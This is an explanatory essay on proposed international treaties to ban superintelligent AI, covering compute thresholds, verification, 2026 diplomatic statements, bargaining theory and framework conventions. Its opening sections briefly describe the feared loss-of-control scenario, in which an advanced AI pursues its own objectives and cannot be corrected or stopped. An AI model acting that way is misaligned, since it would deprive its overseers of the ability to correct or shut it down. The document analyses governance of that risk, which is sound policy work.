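# Why an international treaty on AI risk is proposed before its contents are settled: the record of arms-control and climate agreements

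## What an AI treaty would have to settle, and what the proposals leave open

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some politicians have proposed an international treaty to limit the most advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them want it to forbid superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. States have not agreed how to define such a system in law, where to set the limits, or how to check that other states respect them. Supporters still want governments to begin negotiating. They point to treaties whose members worked out important parts only after signing, above all the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the UN climate convention of 1992. Critics raise the specificity objection, which holds that governments should not pursue a treaty, or that no treaty can work, until they know its exact terms.

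A government can "pursue" a treaty by starting talks, which commits it to very little, by signing a text, which commits it to more, or by accepting binding rules, which commits it to the most. A missing definition may do no harm when talks begin but still make a rule unworkable for the companies and inspectors who have to apply it, so an objection to one of these steps does not necessarily apply to the others.

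### The risk, and why advocates want an international answer

Most of these proposals are motivated by the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems more capable than people might act in ways that people could neither correct nor stop. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found this concern alongside more familiar ones, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how soon it could happen, and some think it could lead to human extinction.

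Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for a ban, gives a version of the mechanism in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Developers train advanced AI systems on huge amounts of data instead of writing them line by line, and cannot read most of their internal workings. Companies are also making these systems more autonomous. Miotti argues that a superintelligent system built this way would pursue its own objectives rather than serve as any government's weapon. The case for a ban depends heavily on Miotti's judgement that no technical solution is in sight. Someone who expects researchers to learn in time how to make such systems do what people intend has less reason to want a ban, though perhaps still some reason to want common safety rules.

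Scholefield and colleagues collect three reasons from the literature for not leaving AI risk to national law. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require several countries. The harms would cross borders, and competing states may neglect safety for fear of falling behind. Miotti adds that even if one scientist found a way to control superintelligence, nobody could stop a different company or country from rushing ahead without it. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models on a voluntary basis, could not defend Britain against a superintelligent system built elsewhere.

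The same commentary argues that all governments should be able to agree on a ban, because no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that no one can control. That follows only for governments that believe the technology would be uncontrollable. A government that expects to control its own system may think the technology is worth racing to build, and would have less reason to agree to a ban.

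### How a treaty comes about

A treaty usually begins with a mandate, such as a resolution of the UN General Assembly, in which governments agree to negotiate on a subject and settle who will take part and sometimes a deadline. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This is a step short of a mandate, since two governments can hold a dialogue without committing to write anything.

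In the negotiations that follow, delegations draft a text, mark the disputed wording and bargain until they can adopt a final version, which opens for signature. Signing does not normally bind a state to the treaty's rules. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that governs treaties, a state that has signed but not yet ratified need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

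A signed treaty fully binds a state only after two more steps. The first is ratification, in which the state agrees to be bound, usually after domestic approval; in the United States, two thirds of the senators present must consent. The second is entry into force, the date from which the treaty binds the states that have ratified it. The treaty sets the condition for this, often a certain number of ratifications.

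The gap between signing a treaty and bringing it into force can be very long. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, with its verification system written out down to a list of 321 monitoring stations. It can enter into force only after 44 named countries ratify it. The United States signed at once, but the Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Thirty years after the signing, the treaty is still not in force, despite its detailed terms.

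### Six layers of a treaty

An arms-control treaty, or an AI treaty modelled on one, has six parts: the aim, the central prohibition, the definitions and thresholds, verification, enforcement, and the conditions for changing or leaving it.

The aim is the easiest part of an AI treaty to write. It might be to prevent people from losing control of systems more capable than themselves. The central prohibition sets out what states must not do or allow, in order to achieve that aim. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes one in treaty language. Each state would prohibit the civilian and military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", and would allow systems between that threshold and a lower "Danger Threshold" only under regulation.

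Definitions and thresholds determine where the prohibition starts. Most proposals use a compute threshold, a limit on the total calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models may be more dangerous. In the review by Scholefield and colleagues, the level at which international rules would begin varies by a factor of ten thousand, from 10²¹ FLOP in Miotti's draft to 10²⁵ in the plan of the campaign group PauseAI, with others at 10²³ and 10²⁴. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶.

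Even if states agreed on a compute threshold, they would still have to define what counts towards it. Researchers disagree about whether to count only the compute used for a model's initial training or also the compute used to improve and run it afterwards. Some proposals use words instead of numbers. For example, the framework convention proposed by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, distinguishes "tolerable" from "unacceptable" risk.

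Verification is how parties check that others are keeping the treaty, for example through declarations, inspections and monitoring. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) outlines an agreement that would put American and Chinese inspectors on site to approve large training runs. Enforcement is the response to violations. Scholefield and colleagues would let an international network of government AI safety institutes halt a model's development if its risks were unacceptable. Other proposals rely on sanctions or on cutting off the supply of chips.

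The last layer is the rules for amending and leaving the treaty. Amendment is especially important because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a compute threshold that is strict one year may be lax the next. Miotti's 2023 draft therefore has the parties meet at least once a year to review its thresholds. Some researchers would revise thresholds every couple of months. Arms-control treaties commonly let a state withdraw after a few months' notice. A state with enough chips could use those months to begin a training run that the treaty forbade, so the length of the notice period would matter for safety as well as diplomacy.

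Negotiators could not simply settle these layers one at a time, because the definition they choose partly determines how they can verify compliance. A compute threshold is appealing partly because chips are physical objects from a concentrated industry, so outsiders can count them. If states instead defined superintelligence by what a system can do, inspectors would have to test its abilities, which is a much less mature science.

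### What the current proposals contain

Miotti's June 2026 essay in Persuasion covers more layers than the other recent calls. It proposes that the United States first prohibit superintelligence at home, then work with other countries on an agreement to prohibit it everywhere. The essay describes superintelligent systems as vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous, and able to overpower a country's national security institutions. This description makes the danger clear enough, but a company could not tell from it whether its next training run was lawful.

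On verification, Miotti argues that advanced AI needs a large and visible industry. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that builds the lithography machines needed to make them, and the American firm NVIDIA designs most of the leading ones. The data centres draw as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025. This is good evidence that outsiders can find a large data centre, but much weaker evidence that they can tell what runs inside, because the same building and chips can serve ordinary customers or train a forbidden model. Miotti wants a regime of "trust but verify", but does not propose an inspectorate or a right of entry.

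Under the essay's proposal, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation if anyone outside the group tried to build superintelligence. The essay is less clear about what they would do if a member cheated; each member is simply to ensure that nobody develops superintelligence on its own territory. The proposal also has no provision for changing the agreement or leaving it. This is odd, because Miotti expects better algorithms and more efficient chips to reduce the resources that superintelligence requires, perhaps so far that monitoring fails within a few years. The essay treats this as a reason to hurry, but it is just as good a reason to specify how the limits would tighten. Miotti (2026) argued for haste again in TIME in September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urging governments not to wait for "another warning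 shot".

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has moved from hoping for an AI treaty to demanding one. In May, before talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, he said in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* that he wanted the two leaders to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. By mid-September he was calling for a comprehensive treaty, as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). In a post of a few sentences on 20 September, Sanders (2026) said that Trump must negotiate a treaty with Xi, as Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated a nuclear arms agreement in the 1980s, but he gave no terms beyond a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

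Sanders presumably means the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The comparison is awkward for anyone who wants to postpone the details, because Reagan and Gorbachev signed that treaty together with a protocol on inspections and an exchange of data on the missiles.

Sanders has proposed answers to some of these questions in a bill that covers only the United States. His Senate office announced on 3 September, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that he would introduce it with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had safety rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to twenty years, and companies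 would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, also defines superintelligence, and its definition has two parts. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part sets a fairly low bar, since equalling people is enough. In his May statement, Sanders had meant something more extreme, an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control. He would have to choose between the two definitions before offering either to China. The ban also could not be enforced the same way in China, because a federal agency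 can shut down a laboratory in California but not one in Hangzhou.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argue more broadly in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Four days after their article came out in TIME, The Elders, a group of former leaders to which Robinson belongs, published principles on AI. The group wants the United States and China to lead in starting negotiations on common safety standards. It adds that the goal of cooperation is not to slow progress, which puts its position far from Miotti's ban or Sanders's pause. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on The Elders' priorities, also calls for work towards a global body that would set norms.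 Such a body could presumably fill in the other layers later.

Robinson and Üzümcü have also both backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which in September 2025 urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). The signatories named candidates for these limits, including self-replicating AI and any role for AI in nuclear command, but did not propose a particular legal framework, according to The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN to Establish Binding Global AI Safeguards by 2026*. The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, an idea from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, is still lighter. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* presents it as an alternative to heavy-handed regulation.

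The table sets out three of these texts by layer. The Elders' principles stand in it for the approach that Robinson favours.

| Layer | Miotti, June 2026 | Sanders, 20 September 2026 | The Elders, 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep humanity in control and avoid extinction | Stop AI from acting independently of human control | Protect people from existential and other threats |
| Central prohibition | No development of superintelligence | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | Common safety standards, for negotiators to write |
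| Definitions and thresholds | A description in words, no number | Blank | Blank |
| Verification | Watching chip supply and data centres; no inspectorate | Blank | Blank |
| Enforcement | Export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against outsiders | Blank | Accountability for developers, in general terms |
| Change or exit | Blank | Blank | Blank |

Some of the gaps exist because the proposals appeared as magazine essays or social media posts, which don't usually include details such as amendment clauses. The same people have written detailed rules when they set out to, as Miotti's 2023 draft and the Sanders-Casar bill show, but the details do not match. Depending on the proposal, international rules would begin at 10²¹ or 10²⁵ FLOP, and a ban would begin where a machine equals a person across a broad range of tasks or only where it could overpower an army. These rules would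 cover very different systems, and some would stop work that others would allow. Negotiators could open talks without choosing among them, but they could hardly enforce a ban until they had chosen.

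## The argument for negotiating before the details are known

Supporters of starting early point out that governments seldom know the final rules when they begin to negotiate, because working out the rules is most of what negotiators do. Their argument has the following steps.

1. States share a clear aim: nobody should build superintelligence until people know that it is safe.
2. When states share a clear aim, they can work out the details by bargaining.
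3. States can revise a treaty later, so the first version does not have to be right.
4. Inspectors could verify limits on AI, and governments could enforce them.
5. Waiting would cost more than starting early, because diplomacy is slow and AI is advancing quickly.

Most supporters conclude that governments should start talks now. Some also conclude that states could sign a treaty with questions still open, since many treaties contain procedures for updating their rules. In the boldest version of the argument, companies would have to respect the treaty's aim even where no exact rule yet applied. If a company found a way around the rules, governments would order it to stop and then rewrite the rules.

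Starting talks needs less justification than signing an unfinished treaty or accepting binding rules. Governments can start talks when they only suspect that they share a problem, but a government that signs an unfinished treaty has to trust whoever will finish it. A government that accepts binding rules has to tell its companies what the rules forbid, and will want some assurance that its rivals are obeying them too. Verification therefore matters most once rules are binding, since delegations can discuss inspections before anyone knows how to carry them out.

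### What governments said in autumn 2026

People who make this argument agree on what to stop, but a treaty needs states to agree. In the autumn of 2026, many governments stated their positions publicly.

The broadest statement was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, on 21 September 2026. Frontier models are the most capable ones. The signatories declared that AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control. They wanted companies to test models before release and to give outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and call states together when AI systems cross "capability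 thresholds". They did not suggest what the thresholds should be, and they proposed neither a treaty nor a ban.

Reports differ on how many countries signed the call. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, gave the number as 22, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission. The published list has 22 names, but they include both Finland's President Stubb and its prime minister, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. That leaves 20 countries, which matches the press release from Stubb's office, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The call stayed open to other leaders, so later totals may be higher.

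Which countries had not signed matters more than the exact count. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not signatories. Most companies building the most capable models are American or Chinese, so the signatories could not control the technology by themselves even if they agreed on everything. Countries that had not signed were not necessarily opposed, though. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20.

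On 22 September, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Kovac (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. Trump compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change, and argued that whoever masters the technology first wins. Earlier that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

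Trump has nevertheless kept talking to China. He and Xi Jinping had already discussed AI guardrails once in 2026 without signing anything (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI stay under human control (The Business Times, 2026, *'Under human control'*), and the two agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Roytburg (2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time.

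Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one of them was that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In China's account, Xi called for AI to remain always under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military pledge will work. Trump also still seemed opposed to wider rules, judging by Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety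 cooperation* (2026), published on the day of the meeting.

Reports of these talks are easy to misread because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. The White House said Xi had agreed to use the term too, CBS News reported. When Bessent said "SI" should not act alone in major military actions, he meant AI of any kind, including systems that armies could use today. BigGo Finance reported that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without defining it, so the report doesn't establish that they discussed the systems campaigners want to ban.

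France, which had not signed the September call, produced its own on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering loss of control among other risks, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. The companies also promised shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text is too weak. The Paris signatories promised more than the September ones, but there were far fewer of them, and again neither the United States nor China signed.

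### Whether "human control" can guide a negotiation

An aim helps negotiators if it lets them rule out some proposals. The supporters' aim, that nobody should build superintelligence until people know it is safe, does this quite well. For example, a treaty that only required companies to report accidents would plainly fall short.

"Keep AI under human control" is much looser. Bessent could say the United States had met it by keeping a person involved in decisions to launch major military operations. The companies that signed in Paris could say they had met it with a shutdown mechanism, and the governments behind the September call might be satisfied with tests before release. All of them could do this while racing to build superintelligence, which Miotti and Sanders want to forbid.

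The phrase also leaves open which humans should be in control. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. An official who thinks this way can sincerely favour human control while meaning American control. Chinese officials may well think the same way about Chinese control.

Critics of the treaty argue that this conflict runs deeper than the one between the nuclear powers. Soviet and American leaders both expected to lose terribly in a nuclear war, so each had a strong reason to avoid one. A government that expects to control its own superintelligence and win with it has no such reason, and might even join a ban to cheat. Supporters think this expectation is mistaken, but governments act on what they believe, and Trump told the UN that the first to master AI wins. Some supporters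 accept that officials would have to change their minds about this before agreeing to a treaty. If so, campaigners still have to create the shared aim before they can argue from it.

The autumn statements show enough common ground for talks about incident reporting, testing or the military use of AI, but they do not show that the leading AI powers want to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Negotiators who start from a broad purpose may never agree on what it requires, as World Health Organization members found when they negotiated a pandemic agreement. One suggestion is to give any new AI body a very narrow mandate, so that governments can see what they are handing over and what they are keeping. That is sensible, but it requires governments to settle at least the treaty's scope early.

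### How bargaining fills in the terms

Trade agreements show how states get from an aim to a set of rules. Two countries agree in principle that they want more trade, without knowing what the final rules will be. Each wants to protect certain industries or standards, some of which conflict with what the other wants. Over several rounds, the delegations learn what the other side cares about, offer concessions and write compromises. Sometimes they discover that their red lines are incompatible, and the talks fail.

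Supporters use the same reasoning against the common complaint that China, or the United States, would never agree to an AI treaty. A government may dislike one draft but accept a similar one in return for concessions elsewhere, and outsiders cannot know its limits until talks begin. In September, Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN and within days agreed to a safety channel with Xi, which fits this argument to some extent. But he had refused a global scheme and the channel involves only two countries, so he may not have changed his position at all. Governments also reveal some of their limits without talks. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which suggests that Washington would be reluctant to give up its hardware lead in a deal.

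Full drafts of a treaty already exist, such as MIRI's, though people who complain that nobody knows what a treaty would contain sometimes overlook them. Supporters of early talks do not necessarily expect much from these drafts. They argue that a complete scheme written before negotiations seldom survives them, and cite the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. A draft can still be useful if no government adopts it, because officials can use it to see what they would have to give up and work out which parts they could accept.

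Supporters mostly cite nuclear weapons as evidence that bargaining works. States broadly agreed that nobody should fight a nuclear war, and over several decades they wrote a series of treaties on parts of the problem, from testing to the spread of weapons. One version of this argument wrongly dates the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against missiles, to 1974. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in May 1972. In 1974 they signed a protocol that cut the number of permitted defence sites from two to one for each country.

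Nuclear powers have not generally adopted a policy of no first use, which is a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless someone else does so first. The claim that they have is a more serious mistake. China has made that promise since 1964, and India makes it with exceptions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Pakistan all keep the option of using nuclear weapons first. They all want to avoid a nuclear war, but they have not adopted one of the simplest rules that might help prevent it.

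The ABM Treaty supports part of the argument rather well, since the American and Soviet governments began negotiating before they knew the details, although they settled them before signing. When their delegations began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in November 1969, they had not agreed whether to limit defensive missiles, offensive missiles or both. They took two and a half years to settle this. The treaty Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972 allowed each country two sites with at most 100 interceptor missiles at each, and each side could check on the other with satellites and other technical means of its own. The 1974 protocol shows that they could also revise a treaty quickly when both wanted to.

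The negotiators left one important matter, future technology, unsettled. In an agreed statement attached to the treaty, they said the two sides would discuss how to limit any future missile defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. In 1985, when the United States was working on defences in space, the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed it to develop and test such systems. The Soviet government disagreed, and so did several of the Americans who had negotiated the treaty. An AI treaty would deal almost entirely with future technology, so leaving that part for later would postpone most of the negotiators' work.

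### Uncertainty, flexible treaties and hard bargaining

Oran Young argued in *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989) that states often find it easier to agree when they know less, because they bargain behind a "veil of uncertainty". If a government cannot tell how a rule will affect it in ten or twenty years, it has a reason to choose one it could accept whatever its position turns out to be. Once it knows whether it will win or lose, it fights for the version that favours it. This is a good reason to begin negotiating early, before governments' positions are fixed.

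No government knows which country would suffer first if people lost control of an AI system, so all of them have some reason to want protection. But they know much more about who leads in AI today. A cap on training compute at the present level would help preserve the American lead, and the United States and its closest rival would both see that at once. Young's article also partly supports those who want details first, because it lists simple, obvious solutions and credible ways of checking compliance among the conditions for success. Negotiators who lack both may fail even if uncertainty about the future gives them a reason to cooperate.

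In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Barbara Koremenos modelled states that want to cooperate but do not know how the gains will be divided. They can deal with this uncertainty by making an agreement for a limited period, seeing how it works, and then renegotiating. This protects each of them from being stuck with a bad bargain, but they have to go through the work of negotiating again. The main example was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ran for 25 years before its members had to decide whether to extend it. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos tested the idea on a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that states were more likely to limit a treaty's duration when they faced more uncertainty.

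This supports the claim that the first version of a treaty need not be right, but the claim depends on the states meeting again on roughly equal terms. If one of them built superintelligence before the second agreement, it might have no reason to renegotiate if it could control the system, and there might be no second round if it could not. A provisional AI treaty would therefore, from the start, have to prevent states from building superintelligence, even if it left much else open.

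James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) gives a reason to expect trouble in negotiations. Fearon divides cooperation into two stages, bargaining over the terms and then enforcing them. Enforcement is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. But a longer future also makes the terms worth more, so each state has a stronger reason to hold out for better ones.

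This effect can be large. Suppose a state gains one unit a year from better terms and loses five for each year without a treaty. If the treaty will last five years, the better terms are worth five units in total, and the state gains by holding out only if it gets them within a year. If the treaty will last fifty years, they are worth fifty units, and the state could hold out for almost ten years and still gain. This calculation leaves out a lot, including the chance that the other side never gives in, but it shows why a permanent ban could be much harder to negotiate than a temporary one.

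Koremenos and Fearon are less opposed than they may seem. A short or easily revised agreement lowers the stakes of the first negotiation, so states have less reason to hold out. Campaigners, however, want a ban that lasts until someone can show that superintelligence is safe, which might take decades or never happen. States that expected the ban to last that long would bargain hard over it and, if they left the thresholds for later, over who gets to set them. They would also hold out for less time if delay did them more harm. If the state in the example lost fifty units instead of five for each year without a treaty, it would hold out for less than a year even over a fifty-year treaty. Governments might therefore settle quickly if they were really frightened of losing control of AI, but otherwise they could go on haggling for a long time.

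### The cost of waiting

Supporters think governments are already late. They argue that anyone who expects AI to match people at everything within ten years should worry that talks have not begun, and that anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030 should worry more. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks took two and a half years and involved only two countries. Negotiators who started in January 2027 and worked at the same speed would have a text in mid-2029, which states would still have to ratify. Governments that wait for a crisis would also lose the chance to try out definitions and inspection methods without much pressure.

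Starting early also has drawbacks. Supporters acknowledge that delegations may settle on a poor definition and then find it hard to drop. Leaders may also use the talks as an excuse for doing nothing at home. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an American research and campaign group, responded to the speeches at the UN by demanding measures that any country could take by itself, without waiting for a treaty. He wants licences for AI companies, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause serious harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. He also wants countries to bar from their markets any company that fails basic safety requirements.

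Binding rules could do damage if they came too early. Critics fear that cautious companies would obey a weak ban while secretive governments carried on, much as the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining the convention that prohibited them. The ban would then mainly hold back the people most worried about the risk. This is a serious objection to accepting limits without a way to check them, but it hardly applies to talks, which do not oblige anyone to stop work.

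Supporters also argue that people who think the danger is small should still want negotiations, so that governments can impose rules if they turn out to need them. This argument is convincing for talks, because they require so little. The same people would have far less reason to accept a ban, which could mean giving up useful technology before anyone had established where the danger begins.

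## How a framework treaty works

Governments that want a binding treaty before they have settled its details can use a framework convention, which sets aims, general duties and institutions but leaves specific duties to later agreements. Diplomats have used this form mainly for environmental problems, such as damage to the ozone layer and climate change. The lawyer Nele Matz-Lück (2009) noted in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools* that international law has no official definition of a framework convention and no fixed model for one. Most examples still have a similar structure.

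*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, defines framework conventions by a two-step process. States first accept duties and procedures that they have not fully specified, then specify them in protocols, which are later treaties under the convention. The paper adds that these conventions are usually open to most of the world and are "law-making", meaning that each member must keep its duties whether or not the others keep theirs.

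Governments readily accept a duty to cooperate or to publish reports. They would be far more reluctant to accept a cap on AI training, because a state that kept to the cap while its rival cheated could fall behind. A protocol with such a cap would therefore need rules on what members may do when one of them breaks it.

### The convention, its protocols and its annexes

A framework convention has at least three kinds of clause. One sets the aims of the convention and any later protocols. Another contains the general duties, often worded as taking "measures" or developing "policies and strategies". Although vague, these duties bind members as soon as the convention enters into force. A state that did nothing would break them, but it would be hard to prove a breach by a state that did very little.

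The remaining clauses create institutions, normally a secretariat for administration and a conference of the parties, where member states meet regularly. These institutions may be the most useful part of the treaty for filling in the details later. Without a standing conference, somebody has to persuade governments to resume talks each time a new problem comes up. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, who argues that such bodies also make it harder for states to pick different negotiating partners for each issue, which assures every member a place in later talks.

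To make a protocol, the conference usually sets up a group to negotiate a text for the conference to adopt. A protocol is a separate treaty with its own conditions for entry into force, so each government must then decide whether to ratify it. Suppose 100 states join a convention on AI and 60 of them later ratify a protocol limiting large training runs. The limit binds those 60, while the other 40 still have only the convention's general duties, even if they helped write the protocol. Most framework conventions let only their own members join their protocols, so a state usually cannot accept the specific rules without joining the convention.

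A treaty with a protocol is not always a framework convention. The 1967 protocol on refugees, for example, extended a 1951 convention that already contained detailed rules.

Negotiators often put lists, thresholds and procedures in an annex, a technical part of the treaty that members can change more easily than the main text. An amendment to the main text normally binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification can take years. Under many treaties, a change to an annex binds every member a fixed period after the members' conference adopts it, except those that object in writing. Under the UN climate convention, the period is six months.

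Members could lower a compute threshold in such an annex within a year, without waiting for dozens of parliaments to ratify the change. However, the right to object would badly weaken the new threshold, since the state most likely to object is the one whose training runs it would stop. Members are also limited in what they can put in an annex. The climate convention restricts annexes to lists, forms and other descriptive material, so its members could not use one to create a new duty to cut emissions.

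The main alternative is what Matz-Lück calls a "piecemeal" treaty, in which states regulate one part of a problem in detail and do not provide for later agreements. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty comes close to this model because its terms are detailed. A declaration like the Paris call of November 2026 is at the other extreme. Governments could issue it without ratification, and companies could sign it, which they could not do with a treaty. But any signatory can drop its promises without breaking international law. A framework convention is legally binding, although it may require little of its members at first.

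Matz-Lück warns that framework conventions and protocols are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible than other treaties, because the same law of treaties applies to them. Governments may find a framework convention easier to accept because they have left out what they disagree about, but they will have to face the same disagreements when they negotiate the protocols.

### The case for a framework convention on AI

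Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention may nevertheless be the most practical treaty for AI, partly because of its wide scope. AI has many uses and comes from a concentrated industry, so separate treaties on safety, military use and the sharing of benefits would affect the same companies and chips, possibly with conflicting rules. A single convention could cover all these subjects, with a protocol for each. Its general duties would also set a minimum, leaving governments free to pass stricter laws at home. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, for example, names taxes and limits on duty-free sales as measures members may use to reduce smoking, and lets them add others.

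Another reason is that the world might otherwise split into two AI regimes. Villalobos and Maas imagine one regime of the United States and its allies, with safety rules mild enough to protect their technological lead. China might lead the other, which would include many poorer countries that felt excluded and would emphasise strict control of risks and fair sharing of the benefits. A framework convention could give both sides a reason to join by including general duties on safety and benefit-sharing, and leave the exact terms to protocols.

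This argument works best when governments disagree about what the rules should contain. At the UN in September 2026, Donald Trump objected to any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and a convention with a secretariat and a permanent conference would be one, however vague its duties. Vague wording could help bring in states that dislike a particular rule, but it is much less useful for persuading a state that opposes the institution itself.

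Villalobos and Maas also want to leave room for later knowledge. They refer to the Collingridge dilemma about controlling technology. Early on, people can still change a technology fairly easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, too much depends on it to change it easily. Detailed rules written now might suit the AI of the 2020s and then remain in force for decades, because large treaties are very hard to amend. Protocols could follow once researchers understood the risks better.

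If members of a framework convention wait for better knowledge before they write any limits, companies and armies may come to depend on the systems the limits would cover, which would make the limits harder to impose. The convention avoids this only if it gives its members enough power to act early.

Villalobos and Maas concede several other drawbacks. A broad convention tends to impose weak duties, and some governments would do only what it required. Some states might ratify the convention but refuse its protocols, which can take years to negotiate. If different states joined different protocols, the regime would fragment after all. Worse, the convention might make it seem that governments had dealt with AI, and so draw attention away from better solutions. They also cite Matz-Lück's observation that states often choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked, in which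 case they should expect the protocols to be difficult to negotiate too.

### A hybrid convention

One proposal is a hybrid convention, a framework convention that already contains specific duties on the points where states agree. In the Basel Convention of 1989, on trade in hazardous waste, members accepted detailed rules for moving waste across borders but postponed the question of who pays for damage until a later protocol. They adopted that protocol in 1999, but so few of them ratified it that it had still not entered into force 25 years later. The hybrid design meant that the detailed rules could operate in the meantime, but the protocol's history is a good reason not to postpone anything essential.

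For AI, Villalobos and Maas would put some prohibitions in the convention itself. They suggest a ban on developing or deploying highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, might pursue goals their developers did not intend, or could easily be misused on a large scale. They want an international institution to verify compliance from the start. If states could not agree on a full inspection system, the convention should at least set up a basic one that the conference of the parties could expand without negotiating a protocol.

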